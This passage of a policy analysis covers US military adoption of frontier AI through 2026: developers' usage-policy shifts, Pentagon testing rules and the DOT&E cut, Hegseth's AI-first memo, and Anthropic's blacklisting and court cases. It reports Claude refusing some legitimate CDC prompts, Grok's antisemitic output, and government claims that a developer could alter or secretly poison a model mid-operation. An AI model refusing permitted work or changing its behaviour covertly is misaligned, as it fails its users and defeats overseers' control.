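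A ban in a usage policy can influence what a developer trains its model to refuse. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that many developers use human feedback to make their models less likely to produce outputs that break their usage policies. The risks that Meta wanted to reduce when it trained Llama 2 closely matched the bans in the model's licence. Lifting a ban also creates a need for new tests. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, warned The Intercept that language models' errors could make military operations less precise and harm more civilians. She had written about these risks with OpenAI researchers, and she saw a shift in the company's new policy from ruling out warfare to complying with the law, which allows a great deal of warfare.

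Supporters of military work argue that it can improve safety. In its 2026 principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI says that working with agencies helps the agencies understand what AI cannot do and identify uses for which it is not ready. Refusing the work does not necessarily keep AI out of the armed forces. After Google withdrew from Project Maven, Palantir took up the work and the programme continued. In July 2025 the Pentagon listed the Maven Smart System among the platforms through which its staff could use the latest generative models.

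The award to xAI supports this argument. It came soon after an update to the company's chatbot, Grok, after which the chatbot made antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". If the Pentagon was willing to buy from xAI despite this, a refusal by more careful developers would have left it with fewer good options. But a careful developer improves safety only if it can tell a military customer that a model is not ready, and the customer listens. The July announcement named no missions or tests, so outsiders could not check whether this was happening.

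Critics can answer that each withdrawal made the next one easier. OpenAI's record fits this argument best. The company began with cybersecurity research, moved on to a general process for approving partnerships, then to air defence, and then to work across many kinds of mission. Each step went only slightly further than the last. The pattern resembles the chain of precedents that Vaughan described at NASA.

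The evidence across companies is weaker. Defense One's *Can OpenAI power military drone defenses?* (2024) called the new attitude a "sea change" from the days when Google left Maven, and the shared language about democratic values could be a sign of imitation. But the developers were also responding to the same events. On October 24, 2024, the White House issued a memorandum on using AI for national security. OpenAI published its approach the same day, and Meta and Anthropic announced their defence partnerships within two weeks. Both explanations could be right. The changes differ from normalization of deviance in the strict sense, because the developers rewrote their rules for stated reasons rather than relying on the absence of an accident.

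The clearer loss was developers' sole control over the limits. A published ban had applied to every customer, and only the developer could change it. Once a contract set the limits for a military customer, that customer could ask for different terms. The Pentagon did so in 2026, and OpenAI agreed to allow use "for all lawful purposes", according to Fortune (2026).

### Staff dissent in 2018 and 2025

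In 2018 Google's employees acted as a check on its management, although they had no formal power to stop a contract. Many objected publicly, and within about two months of the petition Google had decided to let the contract lapse and had published its principles.

OpenAI's employees had less effect in December 2024. In internal messages described by The Decoder, some doubted that the company could limit its Anduril work to drones and asked how it would prevent use against aircraft with people aboard. Their question was fair, since the companies' announcement, reproduced in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), included "legacy manned platforms" among the threats to allied forces. Patriot crews had also been defending people when they shot down two friendly aircraft. Other employees supported the partnership, and the company's leaders defended it.

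After Google dropped its pledge in February 2025, several employees expressed dismay on an internal message board (Langley, 2025, *Google employees respond after company drops its promise on AI weapons*). In Truthout's *Google Drops Pledge to Not Use AI to Develop Weapons, Surveillance Technologies* (2025), one worker said that many colleagues did not want Google in the "business of war". Google did not restore the pledge, and it received its Pentagon contract five months later.

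The visible protest was much smaller than in 2018, but that does not prove that opinion inside Google had changed. Business Insider, which published Langley's report, saw posts that employees chose to share, which cannot measure opinion across the company as a survey could. The 2018 protesters also had an easier target, because they could ask Google to cancel a named project. In 2025, employees were objecting to the removal of a few sentences from a policy. The July contracts gave them little more to organise against, because the Pentagon had not said what the models would do.

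## The Pentagon's testing rules and its January 2026 AI strategy

After the Pentagon announced its July 2025 contracts with four AI developers, reporters asked its AI office, CDAO, whether anyone had tested the models for military work. An official replied that the office was "exercising risk management practices" and would assess the models during prototyping, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the office's predecessor, was puzzled that the official had not simply talked about test and evaluation.

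The Pentagon had rules for testing AI at the time, but most were its own policies, which a Secretary of Defense can change without asking Congress.

### Principles, a directive and a manual

In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for its AI, which should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Reliable" means a system has defined uses and the department tests it for them. "Governable" means people can notice when a system misbehaves and switch it off. The principles had some influence, since Kathleen Hicks cited them in 2023 when she said that most of the AI on offer was not mature enough. A strategy she signed in 2022 also rejected the idea that one ethical review before purchase would be enough, as the naval officer Sean Courtney recounts in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026).

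Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, set out a procedure. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Its strictest rules concern weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has switched them on:

1. Before development begins, senior officials review the proposal. The design must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that the directive leaves vague.
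2. The developers check the hardware and software and test the weapon in realistic conditions.
3. Senior officials review the weapon again before the military fields it.
4. If the weapon later changes, testers check that its safety features still work.

Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive does not ban any weapon. The revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide programmes through the review. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that he thought the aim was to tell commanders and project managers they could go ahead.

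It also left gaps. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that officials could still waive some of the senior reviews. According to a 2019 congressional report cited by Lawfare, no weapon was known to have gone through such a review. Cyber weapons are exempt, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The most important gap for frontier AI developers is that a language model that recommends targets to an officer can stay outside the reviews for autonomous weapons, however heavily the officer relies on it, because the model does not attack anything itself.

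Other guidance covered AI more broadly. In 2023 CDAO published a voluntary toolkit to help project teams apply the ethical principles. In 2024 DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, issued a manual for testing systems that contain AI. The manual requires the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data, since a model could otherwise score well by having already seen the answers.

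Courtney's study also shows why people inside the department were impatient. Each armed service sets its own standard of evidence. If the Air Force certifies a program that predicts faults in aircraft engines, the Navy must evaluate it from scratch before adapting it for ship turbines, and isn't required to read the Air Force's results. Permission to run new software on a military network, known as an authorisation to operate, routinely takes three to six months or longer. Although some of that time improves safety, the services spend part of it repeating each other's work.

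### The cut to the test office

In late May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff from 94 to 46. The office had 82 civilians and 12 military members, and would now have 30 civilians, 15 military members and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He estimated the savings at more than $300 million a year.

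The savings cannot have come mainly from salaries, because $300 million divided among 48 posts is over $6 million each. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* pointed out that the order also ended the office's contractor support. The office therefore probably lost more capacity than the staff cuts alone account for. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that Hegseth's memo did not explain who had done the review, why the office should keep exactly 30 civilians, or how the savings were calculated.

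Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth in June that the decision would "cost service members' lives and waste taxpayer dollars" (Office of Senator Warren, 2025). In October she and Representative Donald Norcross called the cut dangerous and said it put oversight of about $74.5 billion at risk (Bloomberg Government, *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office*, 2025).

The first audit evidence on these predictions came in July 2026, when GAO reported on the office. The staff cuts meant that weapons were reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls", according to Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The lack of documentation matters because commanders cannot keep a faulty weapon out of combat if nobody has recorded the fault. In Afghanistan, Navy commanders had kept unreliable targeting pods out of combat because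 they had the test results.

The following month the Pentagon stopped publishing its weapons testing reports (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). Outsiders learned much of what they know about the failings of Patriot and national missile defence from reports like these.

DOT&E, which had written the manual on testing AI, lost half its staff less than two months before the Pentagon signed up the four developers, though the cut was not aimed at AI.

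### The memorandum of January 9, 2026

Hegseth's six-page AI strategy, issued under the department's new name (Department of War, 2026), ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". It set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects", including a competition to find and test new ways of fighting with and against AI, a project to develop AI agents that help plan and manage battles, and GenAI.mil, a platform that gives staff access to commercial chatbots. Each project had to report progress every month and give a first demonstration within six months.

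In the most quoted sentence, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment. AI researchers use the word for getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend, but in a large bureaucracy it can also mean getting every office to agree. Either way, he decided in advance a question that officials would normally weigh case by case. A tester who asks for another month now faces a presumption that the delay would do more harm than good.

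Hegseth also told CDAO to get the latest models to military users within 30 days of public release, and made this "a primary procurement criterion". Authorisation alone usually takes at least three months, so the deadline puts pressure on everyone who has to check a model. If four developers each released a new model every three months, the Pentagon would have to assess sixteen a year, or about one every three weeks. Because the 30 days begin when a company releases a model, commercial competition sets the pace of military testing.

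For the same reason, the deadline penalises a developer that wants more time after release to examine how its model performs on military tasks, but not one that tests for longer before release. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, advised contractors that speed and readiness to integrate would count as much as past performance.

Under the heading "Wartime Approach to Blockers", Hegseth wanted officials to eliminate blockers in test and evaluation, certification, contracting, hiring and authorisations to operate. A new Barrier Removal Board would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute. Previously, a programme that wanted to skip a test had to persuade the office that had imposed it, but now it can take the test to the board as a barrier, and the office has to defend it.

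Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, runs the board and receives the monthly progress reports, which track how fast the projects deploy their systems. The official who oversees the acceleration can therefore also remove the rules that slow it down. In the Navy's submarine safety programme, by contrast, a manager responsible for cost and schedule cannot approve a departure from a technical requirement. Hegseth gave programmes a way to escalate blockers for "immediate resolution", but he did not give testers a way to escalate safety concerns, like the one the Drell panel had proposed for nuclear weapons.

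The rule on data reverses the burden of proof most openly. An office that refuses CDAO's request for data must justify the refusal to Michael within seven days, but CDAO does not have to justify the request. Similarly, any military exercise that does not meaningfully use AI faces a funding review.

Finally, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by early July. Military customers had needed to ask for exceptions to developers' usage policies, but under the new language a developer that wants a limit stricter than the law has to persuade the Pentagon to make an exception. The provision concerns limits on use and does not itself remove a test, but it led to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

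### What the board cannot waive

The board can waive only non-statutory requirements, so it cannot set aside the law of war or the law that requires operational testing before a major weapon goes into full production. It also cannot cancel the duties that Congress had imposed three weeks earlier in the defence authorisation act for 2026. According to Courtney, these included writing a security policy for AI within 180 days and setting up a team by June 2026 to develop a department-wide framework for assessing models, with performance standards and testing procedures. The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* explained that the act also required a report to Congress on AI security by August 31.

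For frontier models, however, these laws protect less testing than they seem to. The operational testing law was written for major weapons, and a chatbot the Pentagon buys as a service is unlikely to count as one. The 2020 principles, directive 3000.09 and the test office's manual are policies rather than laws, so on a literal reading the board could waive parts of any of them. Until the new assessment framework exists and binds programmes, most testing of commercial models depends on rules the Pentagon can waive itself.

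Hegseth did not abolish any of these rules in January. He did not mention directive 3000.09, which stayed in force, but he told CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo. His order also did not change the developers' own tests.

### Oversight as a blocker, and the danger of arriving late

*Governance as a "Blocker"* (2026), an article from George Washington University's law school, criticises the memo for assuming that more oversight means less speed. It argues that the waiver power makes governance "a negotiable exception" rather than a baseline, and that "any lawful use" clauses shift responsibility for managing risk from the company to the government. Meanwhile, retirements, buyouts and layoffs are reducing the government staff who would do that work. It also objects that Hegseth made "model objectivity" a main criterion for buying AI without giving contracting officers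 a way to measure it.

The point about staffing is the most persuasive. Directive 3000.09 already allowed some waivers, and a waiver can be good practice if a competent person examines the risk and records the reasons, as NASA's procedures required before Challenger. But that takes time and expertise, and the Pentagon had just halved the office with the most experience of judging test results. The article describes a danger built into the arrangement, but does not show that the board has waived an important test.

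Hegseth defended the policy in a speech on January 12. He said that barriers to data, testing and contracting were now "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT team removes barriers to efficient AI development*. He has a point, because delay can also kill people, as it did when troops in Iraq waited for better-armoured vehicles. With AI, if authorisation takes six months, soldiers could be using an outdated model when any member of the public can use a more reliable one. The memo makes a version of this argument, describing new models as "smarter and more robust every day".

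In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) call the removal of non-statutory barriers necessary and long overdue, but they object that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to evaluate what it now buys faster. A model's reliability varies greatly from one task to another. They cite a benchmark on which frontier models gave invented answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from 2025, so its results are a poor guide to the models of late 2026, but even a better average would not show an officer which tasks a new model gets wrong. They also argue that haste can defeat its own purpose, because operators who do not know how a model fails will learn to distrust it and work around it. Patriot's crews made the opposite mistake of trusting their system too much, and both mistakes are more likely when nobody has identified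 how a system fails.

The strength of Hegseth's argument depends on the task. He wanted to give operators AI and gather feedback "within days not years". That can work for a chatbot that fills in travel forms, because the user soon notices a mistake and the harm is small. A wrong target recommendation is harder to learn from, because the officer who approves it may have no independent way to check it and people may die before anyone discovers the error.

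### What had happened by December 2026

The Barrier Removal Board's decisions are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how many waivers it has granted, whether any concerned testing, or whether it has ever refused one. Courtney calls the board a reactive mechanism because it deals with obstacles one at a time and does not create a standard way for one service to accept another's tests. Creating one would have saved time without lowering the standard of evidence.

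The results of the Pace-Setting Projects are also unclear. Kane and Chaudhry reported in August that the Pentagon had missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations and had not commented on the projects' status. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline because someone insisted on more testing, or only because the work was late.

GenAI.mil is the most visible of the seven. The Pentagon launched it in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It started with Google's Gemini, and officials said ChatGPT, Grok and Claude would soon follow. The dispute with Anthropic ended the plan to add Claude. ChatGPT and Grok arrived only on August 31, 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). An official said the department was "moving at wartime speed", but adding the two chatbots had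 taken almost nine months.

Both new models had cleared Impact Level 5, the standard for systems that hold sensitive but unclassified information. That standard covers data security, not the accuracy of a chatbot's answers. The Pentagon intends its version of ChatGPT for unclassified planning, policy, logistics and administration, where most errors should do little harm. There appears to be no public count of the errors GenAI.mil's users have encountered, so outsiders cannot check whether most of them do little harm.

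During the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command used Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Kane and Chaudhry. That averages one target every minute and a half, although many people may have been checking them at once. Early in the war, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that its records labelled as a military facility, an error that NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* attributes to reportedly outdated data. The public evidence does not establish whether an AI model contributed to the choice of target. If one did, testing the model alone might not have caught the problem, because a reliable model can still pass on an error in its data.

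The Pentagon signed its contract with Anthropic six months before the January memo, so the memo cannot be the reason Claude came into use. It does affect how much anyone must prove before the next model takes over the same work.

### Rewriting directive 3000.09

On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for rigorous testing and for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It gives the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, and proposes a test range, subject to funding from Congress.

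Kane and Chaudhry see the order as another case of putting speed before safeguards. Their criticism is partly unfair. They write that the order requires new models to be deployed within a month, but the published text sets no deadline beyond "without delay". The 30-day rule comes from Hegseth. They also complain that no office is responsible for assurance, although the order names the officials who must write the testing methods. Their complaint about money is better founded, because the order cannot provide any.

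A week later Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth how he would reduce the risks of any revision that sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' judgment (Gallego, 2026). A defence official told NOTUS that there was no cause for alarm because a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". But Directive 3000.09 requires only appropriate human judgment over the use of force, which can include a decision to switch on a weapon that then picks its own targets. Horowitz, who had written the 2023 version, was not very worried about a revision because he trusted the military to want weapons that work. The military does have that incentive, but it had not stopped the Army from neglecting Patriot training or the Missile Defense Agency from buying an untested kill vehicle.

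The 90 days ran out in early September, and no revised directive had become public by early December. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was preparing to use more of the weapons the directive covers. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, and an internal memo two months later set near-term deadlines for establishing it, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

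Congress could protect the directive's review from the board by making it law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would do so, with support from both parties. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would also set criteria for testing, forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, and create a central record of failures and near misses. DOT&E would have to ensure that the weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. In the same year's budget request, the Pentagon had asked Congress to cut DOT&E's funding by two-thirds.

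## Anthropic's refusal of the "any lawful use" clause and its blacklisting

Anthropic had resisted the "any lawful use" clause since the autumn of 2025, before Hegseth's January memo made it standard. The Pentagon first raised the clause in talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil. Less than two months after the memo, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to national security.

Much of what is public about the talks comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on August 27. Lin sided with Anthropic on most of its claims, but her account of the negotiations relies on facts that neither side disputed.

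### The two limits

By January 2026, Anthropic's exceptions for the Pentagon covered some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations as well as foreign intelligence analysis. In the talks, Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic relied on the Pentagon to observe both limits, because it could not see what military users typed and had no technical means of blocking a forbidden use or switching off a model that the Pentagon had installed. The government version of Claude had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not intervene. The limits had not previously been a problem for the department, which gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and then the July 2025 contract, while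 both were in force.

From December 4 to March 4, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary who also runs the Barrier Removal Board. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Meanwhile the argument became public. Amodei published a long essay in January that warned about AI in surveillance and autonomous weapons, among other things. Press reports quoted Hegseth as saying the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

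### From ultimatum to removal order

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", according to the company's head of policy, but said other vendors had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, which bars a supplier's products from certain government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

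Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access it wanted. The government's response took a week:

- **February 27:** At 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.
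- **March 2:** Michael wrote a four-page memo setting out the risk.
- **March 3:** Hegseth signed the designation, which reached Anthropic the next day.
- **March 4:** Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and said, "I think we are very close here."
- **March 5:** The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered officials to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic under two laws, one from 2010 that covers the Pentagon's national security systems and a broader one from 2018. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) calls the move unprecedented.

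### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic defended its two limits in different ways. Its argument about weapons has four steps:

1. Language models sometimes produce mistaken or unintended results, and the danger grows when a model acts with little supervision.
2. In a weapon, a mistake can kill the wrong people.
3. Anthropic's training and testing suggest that Claude is not yet reliable enough for this.
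4. Anthropic understands how its models fail, so it should not supply them for a use they are not ready for.

Hegseth apparently did not contest the first three steps in February. The fourth is weaker, because the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model on realistic tasks before approving it, and Anthropic cannot watch how the model performs in the field. The developer's knowledge is a strong reason to take its warning seriously, but it is less clear that the warning should settle the matter. Anthropic could reply that it was deciding only what to sell.

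Anthropic argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance of Americans possible, and that existing law was not written with them in mind. An agency could therefore obey the law and still watch people on a scale that no legislature had considered. Claude might also collect more about Americans than its user intended. If so, a promise to use Claude lawfully does not offer enough protection.

The ban on autonomous weapons was close to a testing standard, because Anthropic's reason for it would lapse once Claude performed well enough. The Pentagon could in principle have resolved that objection with test results. The ban on mass surveillance was a true limit on use. A more reliable model would make the argument for it more pressing, and only Congress could have resolved that objection, by updating the law.

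### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon's case ran roughly as follows:

1. Elected leaders and the officials they appoint decide how the country fights, within limits that the law already sets.
2. A supplier that forbids a lawful use takes part of that decision for itself.
3. Once its model is part of military systems, a supplier that dislikes an operation might withhold the model or change how it behaves.
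4. Troops could then find their software failing in combat.
5. The Pentagon should therefore exclude a supplier that will not allow every lawful use.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank, defended the first two steps. In an AFPI statement, he said a company may decline the government's business but cannot become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". This is a good reason to choose another supplier, and Anthropic did not deny that the Pentagon could do so. To show that Anthropic was dangerous, the Pentagon also needed the third and fourth steps.

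Its evidence for them came from three episodes. Michael said that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Requiring such a call during an operation would come close to giving Anthropic a veto. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California instead treated the proposal as an offer of flexibility, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

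In the second episode, an Anthropic executive questioned a military contractor about the use of Claude in an operation. Media reports in the court record identified the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

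In the third case, from 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. This is the clearest evidence that a constrained model can fail a legitimate user. But the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Accepting "any lawful use" in a contract would not by itself have changed what that model refused.

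The Pentagon's account of the technical danger also changed. In his March 2 memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic showed that it could do neither, because an installed model does not change until the Pentagon approves a replacement. By late March, Michael was instead emphasising the risk from future versions, and the government later argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" one of them.

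That worry is harder to dismiss, because nobody can fully predict how a new model will behave. At the appeal hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But that is true of every developer's models. This unpredictability is also much of the reason Anthropic keeps Claude out of autonomous weapons. In January, Hegseth had decided that imperfect alignment was a smaller risk than moving slowly.

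The government answered that it no longer trusted Anthropic. Trust matters when testing cannot settle a question about a product, because the buyer then has to consider what the seller wants. But Anthropic had stated its disagreement openly and offered to leave, which is weak evidence that it would resort to sabotage.

### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic filed two challenges on March 9. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that the 2018 law sends disputes directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The rest of the case went to Lin in San Francisco.

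On March 26, Lin temporarily blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under the 2010 law. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban*, 2026). Lin's order left the Pentagon free to move to other suppliers by lawful means (Lin, 2026).

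The D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had won back its access to civilian agencies but remained shut out of the Pentagon's systems.

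The final rulings, a month apart, also had opposite outcomes. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's decision, Rao joined him, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

| Question | San Francisco, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| What is a supply chain risk? | The risk that an adversary sabotages or subverts a system | The risk that any person manipulates a product so as to deny its function, whatever the motive |
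| Did Anthropic pose one? | No, because the Pentagon had no articulable basis for expecting sabotage | Yes, because Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No, since there was no emergency to excuse the lack of notice | Yes, since it could respond afterwards |
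| Result | Designation, government-wide ban and contractor ban all unlawful | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain stands |

Both courts can be right about the definition because they were reading different laws. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. It accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but held that under the 2018 law the question "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It also dismissed the point that installed models do not change, reasoning that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions for ever. Reuters quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

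The D.C. Circuit and Lin inferred different motives from the same events. The D.C. Circuit's view fits the February 24 meeting, where Hegseth tied the threat to the contract term and said nothing about Anthropic keeping quiet. Lin's view fits later events. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown as Anthropic engaged "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth's post accused the company of arrogance and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael was also still pursuing a deal the day after the designation. The refusal is probably enough to explain why Anthropic lost its place in the Pentagon's systems, but not why Trump also banned Claude from agencies with no part in national security, or why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from buying it for unrelated work. The government conceded in court that no law authorised Hegseth's order to contractors.

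Lin also found procedural faults. The law allows a designation only if no less intrusive measure would work, and it requires the Secretary to tell Congress which alternatives he considered. Hegseth declared that no less intrusive measure was available, but the record contained no discussion of alternatives. The D.C. Circuit, however, was satisfied that he had chosen "a clean break" over a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude.

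Henderson argued in her dissent that "manipulate" should mean something deceptive, because it appears in the 2018 law beside words such as "sabotage". On her reading, the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The majority's definition is very wide, since every developer trains its models to refuse some requests and so shapes what its product will do for the Pentagon.

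On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. The court had not announced a decision by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to grant a rehearing because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

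### What refusing cost

Anthropic told the court in San Francisco that, if all the measures stood, it would lose between 50 and 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its 2026 revenue. Reuters reports that the company says the designation has already cost it billions, but the figure in the August ruling is a forecast of losses without Lin's injunction. According to the ruling, one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract had already switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation.

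Even so, the forecast indicates how large the threat was. A loss of $2 billion in one year would be about twenty times the annual value of Anthropic's Pentagon contract, which was worth at most $200 million over two years. Most of the danger came from measures aimed at Anthropic's other customers, and Lin blocked those measures. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue kept growing in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because the injunction was already protecting the company.

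The military market was a more definite loss. On September 10 Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified work off Claude, including everything on Palantir's Maven system, and would finish by the end of the month, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The removal order's 180-day deadline had passed around September 1, so for more than six months the Pentagon had kept using a supplier that it called an "unacceptable" threat. But replacing software that many systems depend on takes time, and the later version of the Pentagon's argument concerned future models rather than the ones already installed.

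Michael said the department had been wrong to rely on a single model, whoever made it. He was right, since any supplier can fall behind or fail. He said of the replacements that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok "way faster" than both ChatGPT and Claude, but neither preference nor speed shows how often a model makes a serious mistake. Another official told Vincent that twenty minutes with Claude at home replaced four hours of work on government systems. The official blamed features missing from GenAI.mil, such as the ability to build agents, rather than its models.

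### What the refusal changed

Anthropic kept a safety limit under pressure from a government customer, the kind of pressure that Thiokol's managers gave in to before the Challenger launch. Anthropic had some advantages. It had written its limits down before the dispute, Amodei had defended them in public, and it had a large commercial business to fall back on. It also had months to make its case, while Thiokol's engineers had one night.

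The refusal is much weaker evidence about Anthropic's caution in general, because it concerned limits on use rather than testing. Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy that same week. The refusal also did not bind the Pentagon. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the break, so any practical effect on autonomous weapons or surveillance depended largely on the terms Anthropic's rivals accepted.

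The case also exposed a lack of independent oversight inside the Pentagon. Pentagon regulations under the 2010 law require the intelligence under secretary to assess the risk before a designation. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He said his office had taken over this work for AI in a reorganisation, but the department had not amended the regulation. He finished the memo one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation, which left him little room to conclude that Anthropic was safe.

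Michael considered Anthropic a greater risk partly because the executive had asked questions about a military operation, and that reasoning could discourage useful caution elsewhere. The Pentagon had some reason for concern if a supplier was asking about a sensitive mission. But a developer that never asks how people use its model will have trouble learning where the model fails, especially when it cannot see their prompts. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told the San Francisco court that the government's actions threatened "professional debate" about the technology's dangers.

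Henderson saw the same danger for whichever company replaced Anthropic, since it would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated too. Hegseth could instead have gotten unrestricted models by ending the contract and buying from another company, as Amodei had offered to help him do. If he had done only that, a developer considering a similar limit would have expected to lose a contract. After March, it also had to consider the risk to its business with other customers.

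Many companies and officials took the threat seriously. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists more than a dozen outside briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit and only one supporting the government. Anthropic's supporters included former service secretaries, technology trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that government contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Less than a month before that ruling, Lin had struck down Hegseth's order forbidding contractors to deal with the company.

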